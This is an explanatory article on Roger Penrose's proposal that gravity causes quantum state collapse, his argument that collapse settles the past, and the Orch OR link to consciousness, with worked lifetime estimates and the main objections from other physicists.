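# Roger Penrose on quantum collapse, backward causation and free will, and the objections

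## Quantum measurement, the order of causes, and what Penrose proposes

Roger Penrose (born 1931) is a British mathematical physicist at the University of Oxford who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes. He has argued since the 1980s that quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms and below, is incomplete. In the theory, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once, and a measurement turns the combination into a single state, a change physicists call the collapse, or reduction, of the quantum state. Penrose holds that collapse is a real physical event, that gravity causes it, and that it happens whether or not anyone is looking. More recently he has argued that a collapse also determines what was true before it happened. With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, he has built a theory in which certain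 collapses inside brain cells are moments of consciousness, and both men think it leaves room for free will. Physicists, neuroscientists and philosophers dispute all of these proposals.

### Superposition and the two rules of quantum theory

A quantum state gives the probability of each possible result of each experiment one might do on a system. If a particle can be in a state |here⟩ and can also be in a state |there⟩, the theory allows a further state,

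a|here⟩ + b|there⟩,

where a and b are complex numbers. This is a superposition. Strictly speaking, every quantum state is a superposition of some others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* points out. What puzzles people is a superposition of alternatives that differ visibly, such as a body being on the left of a table and the same body being on the right.

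Experiments show that a superposition differs from ignorance about which alternative holds. Electrons that pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits build up a pattern of light and dark bands on a screen behind it. If each electron had gone through one slit or the other, the screen would show two single-slit patterns added together, without those bands.

Two rules govern how a quantum state changes. The first is the Schrödinger equation,

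iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩,

in which |ψ⟩ is the state, H stands for the system's total energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Penrose calls this smooth evolution U, for "unitary". It is deterministic: the state now, together with the equation, fixes the state at every other time. It is also linear, which means that each part of a superposition evolves just as it would have done alone. The other rule applies when someone makes a measurement. The state then jumps to one of the alternatives, and Penrose calls this jump R, for "reduction". The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, gives the odds. In the example above the particle turns up here with probability |a|² and there with probability |b|², so if a is 0.6 and b is 0.8 the chances are 36% and 64%.

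### The measurement problem

Physicists use U between measurements and R at them, and the combination works extremely well. The trouble is that a measuring device consists of atoms, and U ought to apply to atoms. Suppose a device works properly: if the particle is here its pointer swings to "here", and if the particle is there its pointer swings to "there". Now feed it a particle in a superposition. Because U is linear, the result has to be

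a|here⟩|pointer "here"⟩ + b|there⟩|pointer "there"⟩.

The device is now part of the superposition. Adding a second device to read the first, or a person to read the second, only lengthens each term. Nothing in U reduces the superposition to one term, yet every experimenter finds the pointer in one place. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated this with a cat whose life depends on the decay of a single atom. According to his equation, the cat ends up in a superposition of alive and dead. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, describe the measurement problem as this conflict between a continuous, deterministic U and a discontinuous, probabilistic R, and suggest that "paradox" would be the better word.

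The textbooks also don't say exactly when R takes over. John von Neumann, who set out the two processes in 1932, thought the boundary between the observed system and the observer was somewhat arbitrary, and that one could draw it at the device, at the retina, or further into the nervous system. In practice the choice makes no noticeable difference to the predictions, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what happens in the world when a measurement has a result.

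The physicist John Bell argued that either the state that evolves by the Schrödinger equation leaves something out, or the equation is wrong. David Bohm's theory supplies what is missing by adding particles that have definite positions at all times. Collapse theories change the equation so that large superpositions break down by themselves. Hugh Everett rejected both options. In his many-worlds view, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Other physicists deny that the quantum state describes reality at all. They think it represents what an observer knows or expects, so they find nothing strange in collapse, because the observer is only updating those beliefs after learning a result.

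Penrose is a collapse theorist, so he has to explain why decoherence doesn't make collapse unnecessary. Decoherence is the loss of observable superposition when a system interacts with its surroundings. Interference bands become impossible to detect because air molecules and light carry off traces of where a body is. Hameroff and Penrose accept that this happens but regard decoherence as a practical recipe, because it does not specify which part of the world counts as the surroundings and gives no account of R in an isolated system. They are right that decoherence alone leaves both terms in the total state, though an Everettian would agree and reply that both terms are real.

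### Entanglement

Two particles can share a state that does not reduce to a state for each. The standard case is a pair of particles with spin, a property that gives one of two results, up or down, along whatever axis one measures. In the singlet state the pair has total spin zero:

(|↑⟩|↓⟩ − |↓⟩|↑⟩)/√2.

Alice takes one particle and Bob takes the other, and they travel far apart. By the Born rule, each has an even chance of finding "up". If they measure along the same axis, though, their results are always opposite, whichever axis that is. When their axes differ by an angle θ, their results match with probability sin²(θ/2).

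Under R, when Alice finds "up", the pair's whole state jumps to |↑⟩|↓⟩, and Bob's distant particle goes from having no definite spin along that axis to being definitely "down". Alice cannot use this to send a message, because she cannot control which result she gets. Whatever she does, even if she does nothing, Bob's odds stay at one half, and the correlation shows up only when the two compare results. Physicists call this the no-signalling result.

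Bell proved in 1964 that no local theory can reproduce the quantum predictions for all choices of axis if it assumes that the particles' results were fixed from the start, like the handedness of a pair of gloves packed in separate boxes. Experiments have agreed with quantum theory, but the implications are still controversial. Many textbooks conclude that there were no definite properties to discover. According to *J.S. Bell's Concept of Local Causality* (Norsen, 2007), Bell himself concluded that nature contains influences faster than light.

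### Simultaneity, light cones and the order of causes

Faster-than-light influence is troubling because of what Albert Einstein's special relativity implies about time. In a diagram, time can run up the page and one direction of space across it, with the scale chosen so that light travels along diagonals. The two diagonals through Alice's measurement form an X that divides the page into quarters. A signal no faster than light could travel from her measurement to any event in the upper quarter, or to her measurement from any event in the lower quarter. The upper arms of the X are her measurement's future light cone, and the lower arms are its past light cone. They are called cones because, with a second dimension of space, each pair of arms would sweep out a cone. Events in the left and right quarters are too far away for light to connect them with her measurement in the time available.

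Events on the same horizontal line in this diagram are simultaneous for someone at rest, but the lines of simultaneity tilt for someone moving. Suppose that Alice and Bob are one light-second apart, about 300,000 kilometres, and measure their particles at the same moment by their own clocks. An observer flying from Alice towards Bob at three fifths of the speed of light will calculate that Bob measured first, by three quarters of a second. An observer flying the other way at that speed will calculate that Alice did. In relativity, both orders are equally valid. All observers agree on the order of two events only if light or something slower could travel from one to the other.

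So there is no agreed answer to when Alice's measurement collapses the state of Bob's particle, or even to whose measurement caused the collapse. This hardly matters if collapse is a change in someone's knowledge. If it is a physical event, as Penrose believes, it needs a place in space and time, and his argument about the past starts from the difficulty of giving it one.

Causes are ordinarily assumed to come no later than their effects and to act no faster than light. David Hume included the order in time in his definition of a cause, and relativity added the speed limit. Bell combined the two by placing an event's causes in or on its past light cone and its effects in or on its future light cone, excluding the regions outside both cones. The two constraints are linked, because a cause that acted faster than light would come after its effect for some observers.

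A few philosophers, including Huw Price, have questioned whether causes must come before their effects. Backward causation (or retro-causation) is the idea that an event can help determine how things were earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) distinguishes changing the past, which would make it different from what it was, from influencing the past, which would make it what it was. A coherent notion of backward causation requires only the second. Penrose's proposal belongs with this minority view. Bell, facing the same conflict, was willing to consider a hidden, privileged standard of simultaneity, which would let influences travel faster than light without going backward in time. Penrose instead keeps relativity's treatment of simultaneity and gives up the requirement that causes precede their effects.

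### Three separate claims

Penrose's position contains three claims that popular accounts often run together.

- Gravity causes collapse. A body in two places at once would curve space-time in two ways at once, and Penrose argues that such a superposition is unstable and lasts for a shorter time the greater the gravitational energy involved.
- Collapse fixes the past. When a superposition ends, the surviving alternative turns out to have been the actual one all along, at the level of what Penrose calls classical reality.
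- Consciousness and choice depend on collapse. Suitably organised collapses in the brain, in protein tubes called microtubules, are conscious moments, and they can influence what a person does.

Penrose's claim about gravity does not depend on his ideas about minds, and it does not require backward influence. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at essentially the same lifetime for superpositions in the 1980s by a different route that did not involve minds. In their 2014 paper, Hameroff and Penrose wrote that a collapse happens "simultaneously (in effect)" across everything in the superposition, which is hard to interpret because observers can disagree about what is simultaneous.

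Penrose's claim about the past comes from relativity. The central case in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality* (Penrose, 2026) is a body in two places at once. Its collapse looks absurd to fast-moving observers unless the outcome already held when the superposition began. This step requires collapse to be a real event but does not require gravity to cause it, so the same puzzle would arise in a rival theory of physical collapse.

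The claim about consciousness depends on the one about gravity and adds a good deal to it. Hameroff and Penrose write that their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), adopts gravitational collapse and then "goes further". Orch OR could be entirely wrong even if gravity does cause collapse. A laboratory demonstration of gravitational collapse would remove one obstacle to Orch OR without showing that brains use such collapse.

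### Collapse first, consciousness second

Penrose holds that collapse gives rise to consciousness, and readers often confuse this with the older view that consciousness causes collapse. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed that a quantum state collapses when a conscious observer becomes aware of the result, so that the mind acts on matter in a way physics does not describe. Writers sometimes wrongly credit von Neumann with this idea too, but he allowed the boundary between observer and observed to fall well short of anyone's awareness. Bell mocked the idea by asking whether the world's wave function had waited thousands of millions of years for a single-celled creature to appear. The philosophers Chalmers and McQueen develop a modern version in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), though they grant that few specialists support it.

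Penrose has no such problem, because on his account collapses happened long before there was life. A survey of the field, *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), sums up his and Hameroff's view as "collapse causes consciousness". That gets the direction right but is a little loose, because in Orch OR an organised collapse is itself the conscious moment. Hameroff and Penrose attach a tiny "proto-conscious" element to every other collapse, but do not count it as consciousness proper. In their theory, collapse occurs when the gravitational criterion is met, and the observer's mind does not cause it.

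### How the proposal developed

Penrose linked mind to collapse in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), a popular book which argued that human understanding is more than computation and depends on new physics. The book did not identify a convincing place in the brain where that physics would operate. Hameroff, who had long studied microtubules, recalls in *Orch OR* that he read the book and thought they could be that place. Penrose says in Closer To Truth's *Roger Penrose and Me* that he had never heard of microtubules until Hameroff wrote to him. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) took up microtubules and gave a longer version of the case against computation, which rests on Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. The two men presented Orch OR in the mid-1990s and reviewed it at length in 2014.

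Backward influence became prominent later in Penrose's work on collapse. In a March 2021 lecture at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, *On the Interplay Between General Relativity and Quantum Mechanics*, he proposed that "curious retro-active aspects of quantum and classical reality" might solve the puzzle of collapse. His 2022 chapter "New physics for the Orch-OR consciousness proposal" combined the backward step with the theory of consciousness. French, reviewing *Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, the volume that contains the chapter, quotes Penrose's description of a "strange" picture in which the surviving alternative was "retroactively pre-determined by the 'choice' that would later be made". French finds it unclear what "objective" means in this picture.

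Penrose returned to the idea in a new introduction to his book *Fashion, Faith, and Fantasy*, due for reissue in October 2024. He told his biographer that the effect reaches only a limited way into the past, perhaps a brief moment, perhaps longer (Barss, 2024, *Roger Penrose's Unfinished Business*).

The retro-causality paper is dated November 2025 and appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of a memorial symposium for the physicist Basil Hiley. It deals with gravity, relativity and entangled spins. Consciousness appears only in the reference list, in the title of the 2022 chapter, and free will does not appear at all. Any argument from backward collapse to free choice therefore has to take its connecting premises from the 2022 chapter, interviews or Hameroff's own writings.

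## Why Penrose thinks gravity causes collapse

In the 1950s, before Penrose, Richard Feynman raised the possibility that gravity causes collapse. He suggested that quantum mechanics might fail for bodies near the Planck mass, which is about a hundred-thousandth of a gram and is calculated from Newton's gravitational constant G, ħ and the speed of light. Gao (2018), in *Does gravity induce wavefunction collapse?*, disputes Penrose's argument but acknowledges that the idea is tempting, because gravity acts on everything, and as bodies get larger, its effects grow and superpositions of position become harder to find.

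One of Penrose's reasons is that the Born rule gives the right probabilities forward in time but not backward. In *Gravity and quantum mechanics* (1992), he imagines a lamp that fires single photons at a half-silvered mirror with a detector behind it. If the lamp has emitted a photon, the rule correctly gives an even chance that the detector receives it. If we know only that the detector received a photon, applying the rule backward gives an even chance that the photon came from the lamp and an even chance that it came from a wall to the side and bounced off the mirror. But it almost certainly came from the lamp, because a wall that ejected such a photon would break the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of disorder to increase. Penrose traces that law to the very smooth gravitational field of the early universe, and infers that gravity and the collapse rule belong to the same undiscovered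 physics. The inference is loose, because anyone who knows that walls don't emit photons this way will get the right answer, whatever they believe about collapse.

### Two space-times and an uncertain energy

A more direct argument appeared in Penrose's *On Gravity's role in Quantum State Reduction* (1996). It starts from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which a mass curves the space-time around it and falling bodies follow the curvature. Take a rock in a superposition of two positions. Each position goes with its own curvature, so if the rules of superposition hold for gravity too, the full state is

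a|rock left⟩|space-time 1⟩ + b|rock right⟩|space-time 2⟩.

Ordinary quantum mechanics assumes one fixed background, in which "left" and "right" have a meaning even without a rock there. General relativity has no such background. Christian's *Why the Quantum Must Yield to Gravity* explains this through a puzzle that delayed Einstein for two years. If one slides the gravitational field in an empty region across the underlying points, the result also satisfies the equations. Einstein eventually concluded that this is the same physical situation described differently, because a point has no identity apart from the fields there. Physicists call this feature of the theory general covariance. It means that when two space-times differ, nothing determines which point of one is the same place as a given point of the other.

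There is also no definite way to match their times. Oosterkamp and Zaanen (2014) illustrate this with an imaginary clock containing a massive object that can be in a superposition of two sizes. The object has the same mass in both states, but time runs slower in the one with the smaller radius, so the superposition combines two rates of time.

This matters because quantum theory ties energy to the flow of time. In the Schrödinger equation, the energy operator acts on a state in the same way as iħ d/dt. A state with an exact energy is stationary, meaning that nothing observable about it changes. If the rock at rest on the left and the rock at rest on the right are both stationary states with energy E, then in standard quantum theory every superposition of the two is also stationary with energy E. Penrose objects that the d/dt for the left-hand state and the d/dt for the right-hand state belong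 to different space-times, so no single d/dt applies to the superposition and it has no exact energy.

Up to this point Penrose is drawing consequences from two accepted theories, on the assumption that both hold for a rock in two places. To say how inexact the energy is, he has to estimate. He considers weak gravity and slow bodies, and lets the two space-times share a common time coordinate. At each point he takes the acceleration with which a small object would fall in each alternative, a₁ and a₂, squares the difference, and adds up the results over all space:

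E_G = (γ/G) ∫ |a₁ − a₂|² d³r.

Here γ is a positive number that the argument leaves open. The choice of this integral is a judgement about what counts as a good measure of mismatch, and other measures are possible. What follows from it is algebra. Newton's law of gravity converts the accelerations into mass densities ρ₁ and ρ₂, giving

E_G = 4πγG ∫∫ [ρ₁(r) − ρ₂(r)] [ρ₁(r′) − ρ₂(r′)] / |r − r′| d³r d³r′.

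With γ = 1/(8π), this is the energy needed to pull two coinciding copies of the rock apart to the two positions if gravity were the only force between them.

Penrose used considerable judgement in choosing the formula. In 1992 he first tried the energy of one copy of the body in the gravitational field of the other, which is Gm²/d for a mass m and a separation d. That energy shrinks with distance, so widely separated superpositions would have lasted longest, the opposite of what he wanted. About ten weeks after presenting the idea at a conference, he replaced it with the energy needed to pull the two copies apart from the same position.

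### From an uncertain energy to a lifetime

An unstable atomic nucleus has a slightly uncertain energy, and the greater the uncertainty, the sooner the nucleus tends to decay. Penrose proposes that the superposed rock behaves in the same way and decays into one position or the other after an average time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

This is an analogy. In *Exploring the unification of quantum theory and general relativity*, Howl, Penrose and Fuentes (2018) acknowledge that quantum theory alone does not yield the decay, and that they are assuming some higher theory that quantum theory and general relativity both approximate. They also borrow from nuclear decay the assumption that the process has no memory, so that the chance of a superposition surviving for a time t is e^(−t/τ). Anandan, in *Quantum Measurement Problem and the Possible Role of the Gravitational Field*, treats both the lifetime and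 the energy measure as postulates and tries to fill a gap in them. The gap is that E_G depends on where the rock might be but not on a and b, so a superposition that is 99% on the left should last no longer than an even one. In Anandan's extension, it would last about 25 times as long.

Penrose later reached E_G by another route, which he presented in *On the Gravitization of Quantum Mechanics 1* (2014). It relies on the equivalence principle, the rule that a gravitational field is locally indistinguishable from an acceleration. As Howl and colleagues set it out, one can describe a particle near the Earth in laboratory coordinates, with a gravitational force, or in falling coordinates, with none. For a particle of mass m and a downward acceleration **a**, the two wave functions differ by the factor

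exp[(im/ħ)(t³a²/6 − t **r**·**a**)].

Such a factor doesn't change the probabilities of position. In quantum field theory, however, the t³ term gives the two descriptions different states for empty space, and one cannot legitimately add states built on different versions of empty space. The problem doesn't arise with a single Earth, because one can use a single description throughout. With a rock in two places, there are two falling frames at every point, and the superposition combines states from both. Howl and colleagues assume that the conflict takes time to build up, measure it by |a₁ − a₂|², and arrive at the same E_G. This version explains why Penrose attributes collapse to gravity and not to electricity, which has no equivalence principle. It still depends on the choice of measure and the comparison with a decaying particle.

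### A drop of water in two places

For a uniform sphere of mass m and radius R, displaced by much more than its own width, the double integral comes to

E_G ≈ (6/5)Gm²/R, which gives τ ≈ 5ħR/(6Gm²).

A drop of water with a radius of 1 micrometre has a mass of about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg, so its E_G is about 1.4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Dividing ħ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) by this energy gives about 0.08 seconds.

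| Radius of drop | Mass | E_G | Lifetime τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 micrometre | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁸ J | about 2 hours |
| 1 micrometre | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ J | about 0.08 seconds |
| 10 micrometres | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² kg | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁸ J | about 0.8 microseconds |

The lifetime falls so steeply because mass grows as the cube of the radius. E_G is proportional to the mass squared divided by the radius, so it grows as R⁵. A drop ten times wider therefore collapses a hundred thousand times sooner. For a single proton, the same formula gives a lifetime of more than ten million years, so no one would notice the effect in experiments on particles.

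E_G depends much less on distance once the two positions stop overlapping. When the two spheres just touch, E_G is 7/12 of its value at infinite separation. For displacements much smaller than the sphere, E_G grows as the square of the displacement, so a superposition with such a small displacement can last a long time.

Published lifetimes differ because authors use different numerical factors. The table uses γ = 1/(8π), which puts a factor of ½ in front of the double integral. *Towards a theory of wavefunction collapse Part 1* (2017) says the original papers used a factor of 1, which halves every lifetime, but that a consistent derivation gives ½. Setting γ = 1 makes E_G 8π times larger, or about 25 times, and cuts the micrometre drop's lifetime to 3 milliseconds. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reports the same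 factor of 8π between the conventions that experimenters attribute to Diósi and to Penrose. Penrose's rough figures from 1992 for the three drops, about a day, a second and a hundred-thousandth of a second, are more than ten times longer than those in the table. These disagreements barely move the boundary between small and large, because a drop's lifetime varies inversely with the fifth power of its radius. The radius at which a drop lasts one second is 0.6 micrometres with γ = 1/(8π) and 0.3 with γ = 1.

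Christian finds such numbers "strikingly realistic" because they put the change from quantum to classical behaviour roughly where everyday experience suggests. But decoherence destroys any observable superposition of a water drop far sooner than gravity would under this formula, so everyday experience would look the same even if the formula were wrong.

### Diósi's route to the same lifetime

Lajos Diósi reached this lifetime by asking how precisely one can measure a gravitational field, as he recounts in *On the conjectured gravity-related collapse rate E_Δ/ħ of massive quantum superpositions* (Diósi, 2021). One way to measure the field is to watch a test body fall. If the body is light, its uncertain momentum blurs the reading, but a heavy body disturbs the field with its own gravity, by an amount that is uncertain because the body's position is. Even with the best choice of mass, the measured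 acceleration has an error of about √(ħG/VT), where V is the volume and T the time over which one averages.

Diósi then treats this limit on measurement as a real, random fluctuation in the gravitational potential, present even in empty space. The fluctuation affects the two halves of a superposition differently, so the phase relation between them drifts and is lost at the rate E_G/ħ.

Penrose gives only a timescale for collapse, whereas Diósi gives a full stochastic dynamics, an equation for how any system's state changes from moment to moment under a random influence. Because this randomness disturbs every particle in the universe, Diósi's model, unlike Penrose's argument alone, predicts faint heating and radiation that experimenters can look for. The two men also disagree about whether collapse is smooth or sudden. As of October 2026, Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, still describe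 Penrose's proposal as a criterion for how long a superposition lasts, without a law for how its state evolves.

If a body's mass sits in point-like particles, the double integral diverges and collapse should be instantaneous. Diósi and Penrose both avoid this by spreading the mass out. Diósi's model spreads each particle over a small distance R₀, which experiments can constrain. Penrose uses the spread of the particles' own quantum states, which avoids a new constant. A larger R₀ slows collapse, but *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model* (2024) points out that to solve the measurement problem, the model must still collapse any visible object before anyone could see it in two places.

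Penrose and Diósi reached the same formula by independent arguments, but their agreement is weaker support for it than it seems. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* says the agreement may be a coincidence, since the theories are otherwise quite different. Both men also work in the Newtonian approximation with G, ħ and two arrangements of mass, and Diósi himself says that the rate is based on dimensional considerations, which leave few possible formulas. He and Antoine Tilloy later derived the exact rate, including the factor of ½, but they assumed that something continuously measures all the mass in the universe.

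### Objections to the argument

Christian agrees with Penrose that gravity requires a change to quantum theory, but argues that Penrose's formula fails for slow bodies in weak gravity, the cases Penrose applies it to. In those cases, the correct limit of general relativity is Newton–Cartan theory, which describes Newtonian gravity as curvature. In the strictly Newtonian case, changing from one alternative's flow of time to the other's also changes the gravitational potential and multiplies the wave function by a phase factor. These changes cancel out and the equation of motion keeps its form, so the uncertainty in energy is zero and the superposition's lifetime, ħ/0, is infinite. The changes fail to cancel only if the two alternatives rotate relative to each other. Christian therefore proposes testing superpositions of electric currents running in opposite directions around a superconducting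 ring, though he estimates that the effect would need around 10²¹ electrons.

Howl and colleagues agree that a purely Newtonian treatment gives no uncertainty in energy, but hold that the principles of general relativity still apply when its numerical corrections are negligible. The disagreement is then about the phase factor. Christian regards it as harmless, while Penrose takes its t³ term as a sign that the two alternatives cannot be combined for long. Diósi accepts the lifetime formula but calls the phase trivial. He reads it as the kinetic energy of a falling body, ½Mg²t² for a mass M falling with acceleration g, which adds up over time to Mg²t³/6. Penrose's retro-causality paper cites a recent experiment that confirms the phase, but the ordinary Schrödinger equation predicts it too, so the experiment does not show that the phase leads to collapse.

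Gao objects to the comparison with unstable particles. A nucleus decays within a single space-time, where time is well defined. Its decay follows from the ordinary, deterministic evolution U and from its interaction with surrounding fields, and an unstable atom in specially designed surroundings may not decay at all. Penrose's collapse, however, is supposed to be spontaneous and random, and to violate U. The two uncertainties in energy have such different origins that a lifetime for one implies nothing about the other. Gao adds that Penrose probably meant the analogy only to make the idea plausible. That seems right, but the analogy is the only step from an ill-defined energy to an actual collapse.

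Gao's other main objection is that the collapse comes too late. If a superposition of two space-times is ill-defined, it is ill-defined from the moment it forms, but Penrose's collapse happens only after 0.08 seconds. If physicists find a consistent way to describe the state during that time, the reason for expecting a collapse disappears. Penrose's defence is that the two space-times match approximately, and that this is good enough for a while. That would explain why small superpositions last. But Penrose does not give a law for the state in the meantime, and without one it is hard to judge whether the problem really grows. Gao concedes that very different space-times might be impossible to superpose at all, though he thinks it unlikely. In that case, collapse would have to happen before the space-times became so different.

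The formula also doesn't determine which states survive collapse. A theory of collapse must explain why a rock ends up on the left or on the right rather than in a combination of both. Penrose suggests that the surviving states are the stationary states of the Schrödinger–Newton equation, in which a particle feels the gravity of its own spread-out wave function. Gao objects that an electron's charge is spread out along with its mass, so an electron that attracts itself gravitationally should also repel itself electrically. In a hydrogen atom, that repulsion would be about as strong as the pull of the nucleus and would seem inconsistent with the atom's well-measured spectrum, though he grants that this needs a more rigorous mathematical analysis.

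Gallego Torromé (2021), in *On Penrose's Theory of Objective Gravitationally Induced Wave Function Reduction*, argues that Penrose's argument undermines general covariance, the principle it is meant to protect. Penrose allows a superposition to violate this principle for a while, by an amount that E_G measures. But his argument isn't limited to large bodies, so every superposed electron violates the principle too. Gallego Torromé also thinks the violation should accumulate over the superposition's lifetime τ, giving a total of E_G multiplied by τ, which is about ħ for both an electron and a cat. Penrose would then have to give up either general covariance or the reality of microscopic superpositions. The objection that even electrons violate the principle is hard to avoid. The equality of the totals is less telling, because τ was defined as ħ/E_G, so the product had to be the same. Gallego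 Torromé leaves open whether the later version of Penrose's argument, based on the equivalence principle, avoids the problem.

### Quantising gravity instead

Most physicists who work on gravity and quantum theory would reject Penrose's starting point. By far the most studied approach is to quantise gravity, keeping superposition intact and changing general relativity to fit. String theory is one example. On this approach, a superposition of two space-times is a legitimate quantum state and does not have to collapse. Some evidence also suggests that the conflict Penrose describes is less severe than he thinks. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* reports work on quantum reference frames, which are coordinate systems that can themselves be in superposition. Physicists can use them to make space-time locally flat, as the equivalence principle requires, even around a mass in two places at once.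 If this work holds up, a superposed rock does not violate the equivalence principle, and Penrose's argument that the superposition's energy is uncertain loses its main premise.

Penrose replies that physicists treat the two theories unequally. Everyone accepts that general relativity needs modifying because it predicts singularities, places where it breaks down, but few people think the measurement problem is a reason to change quantum theory. He wants to "gravitize" quantum theory, and believes the case for this is at least as strong as the case for quantising gravity. The comparison will persuade those who already think the measurement problem calls for new physics. An Everettian, who thinks it doesn't, will see only a conflict that quantum gravity may yet resolve. Since no complete theory of quantum gravity exists, neither side can yet show that its approach works, but the two approaches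 make different predictions. One proposed experiment would hold two spheres of 10⁻¹⁴ kg in superposition for 2.5 seconds and check whether gravity entangles them. Howl and colleagues calculate that on Penrose's formula such superpositions would collapse after about 0.01 seconds on average, leaving almost no chance of seeing the entanglement.

### How many physicists favour collapse theories

Collapse theories have few supporters. In a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, 4% of physicists favoured spontaneous collapse, according to The Debrief. Bohm's theory had 7%, many worlds had 15%, and about 17% favoured views on which the quantum state reflects information. The survey had more than 1,000 participants, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. The journal had contacted over 15,000 researchers, according to Slashdot's *Physicists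 Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality* (2025), so those with strong opinions may be over-represented. Even so, only 24% of respondents were confident that their chosen interpretation was correct. Penrose's version presumably accounts for only part of the 4%, since several collapse theories do not involve gravity.

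## Penrose's argument that collapse settles the past

The formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G gives the lifetime of a superposition as measured by a clock at rest near the body. It does not specify which events on one branch are simultaneous with the end of the other branch, some distance away, and under relativity observers can disagree about that. Penrose bases the argument of his 2025 paper on this disagreement.

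### One body in two places

In the paper's first diagram, time runs up the page. At an event O, a small body enters a superposition of moving left and moving right, so two lines climb from O like the arms of a V. When the arms are well apart, the superposition collapses and leaves the body on the left. The right-hand arm ends at an event Q. By laboratory clocks, the left-hand position becomes definite at the same moment, at an event Q*. Penrose does not number his premises, but the argument runs as follows:

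1. Collapse is a physical event. Before it the body has two possible positions, and afterwards it has one.
2. No observer's judgement about which distant events are simultaneous is better than any other's.
3. An observer moving fast to the left judges that Q* comes before Q. For this observer there is a time when the body is definitely on the left, yet the right-hand branch still exists and the body might still turn up there.
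4. An observer moving fast to the right judges that Q comes before Q*. For this observer there is a time when the right-hand branch has gone but the left-hand one is still only a possibility. If that went too, there would be no body at all.
5. A body that is definitely in one place has no chance of turning up in another, and bodies do not vanish.
6. So the body was already on the left before Q*.
7. It was on the left from O onwards.

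Penrose treats step 5 as obvious and simply calls the alternative absurd. He also makes a small slip in saying that the leftward observer's line of simultaneity tilts up on the right. In relativity it tilts up on the left, as his conclusion requires.

Many physicists would reject step 1 because they regard collapse as a change in knowledge or, like Everett, deny that it happens. A collapse theorist could instead reject step 2 and accept, as Bell was willing to do, a hidden standard of simultaneity that would give Q and Q* one true order.

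### How far back the argument reaches

Observers disagree only about a very short period. Suppose the body is a drop of water with a radius of 1 micrometre and its two positions are 10 micrometres apart. Light crosses that gap in about 33 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so the events on the left-hand arm that observers judge simultaneous with Q all lie within 33 femtoseconds of Q*, however fast the observers move. But the superposition began about 0.08 seconds before Q*, a period more than two trillion times as long. Steps 1 to 5 therefore show only that the body was on the left very slightly before Q*, and step 7 needs a further reason.

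One way to supply it is to repeat the argument. If the body was definitely on the left 33 femtoseconds before Q*, some observers will judge that it was already absent from the right up to 33 femtoseconds before that. It must then have been on the left earlier still, or it would have been nowhere. Each repetition goes further back, like a light ray bouncing between the two arms with time reversed, and the repetitions approach O, where the arms meet.

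Penrose offers a picture in which settling the past all the way back to O keeps space-time continuous. In a second diagram, a laser fires a high-energy photon at a beam splitter. On one path the photon strikes a tiny body and pushes it, and on the other it flies off freely, so the body enters a superposition of having moved and having stayed put. The space-times of the two alternatives grow more and more different until one branch ends. If the body's position became definite only at that moment, space-time would jump from a superposition to a single geometry. If the surviving branch was the actual one from the start, its history is smooth throughout. Penrose also wants this smoothness because he thinks it avoids the heating that Diósi's model predicts.

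On this account, the longer a body's superposition lasts, the more of its past the collapse settles. For the drop in the example, the collapse settles about 0.08 seconds. A drop a tenth as wide could stay in a superposition for about two hours if nothing else disturbed it, and its collapse would settle those two hours.

### Classical reality and quantum reality

Penrose distinguishes two levels of reality, which lets him say both that the body was on the left from O and that there was a superposition. *Classical reality* is the single history that leads to the outcome, here the whole left-hand branch from O upwards. *Quantum reality* is the superposed state, in which both branches exist until the right-hand one ends at Q. He has good reason to keep both levels, because the branches could have interfered if an experimenter had brought them back together before the collapse, and a body that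 had only ever been on the left could not produce interference.

Penrose distinguishes classical from quantum reality by what a measurement can reveal about a system's state. Measuring a classical system can show what state it is in. With a quantum system, one has to propose a state and test whether the system is in it, and the result can only be yes or no. In his terms, one can *ascertain* a classical state but only *confirm* or disconfirm a quantum one.

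The Born rule explains the restriction. If the system's state is |ψ⟩, the probability of a "yes" to the question about X is

|⟨X|ψ⟩|²,

where ⟨X|ψ⟩ is a number that measures how much the two states overlap. This probability is 1 if the state is X and 0 if the state is one that excludes X, as "down" excludes "up". In every other case the answer is a matter of chance, and a "yes" leaves the system in state X whatever state it was in before. For example, an electron with spin up along the vertical axis will certainly answer yes to "Is your spin up?" But it will also answer yes half the time to "Is your spin to the right?", and after that its spin is to the right. Someone who receives an electron in an unknown state cannot discover the state by questioning it, because the questions change it. Someone who prepared the electron, and so knows which state to ask about, can check that it is still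 in that state. Penrose writes that the system confirms or disconfirms a state with certainty, but this holds only when the true state is X or excludes X.

Penrose starts from a 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, who argued that quantum theory is incomplete. Under their criterion of reality, if one can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, then something real corresponds to that quantity. Penrose applies this to the question "Is your state X?" When a system is in state X, one can predict the answer "yes" with certainty, and asking does not change the state. By the criterion, the quantum state is therefore something real, even when it is a superposition. Einstein and his colleagues meant their criterion to cover both classical and quantum physics, and they offered it only as a sufficient condition. Penrose accepts this and adds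 that the criterion therefore misses a difference between the two levels in what one can ask.

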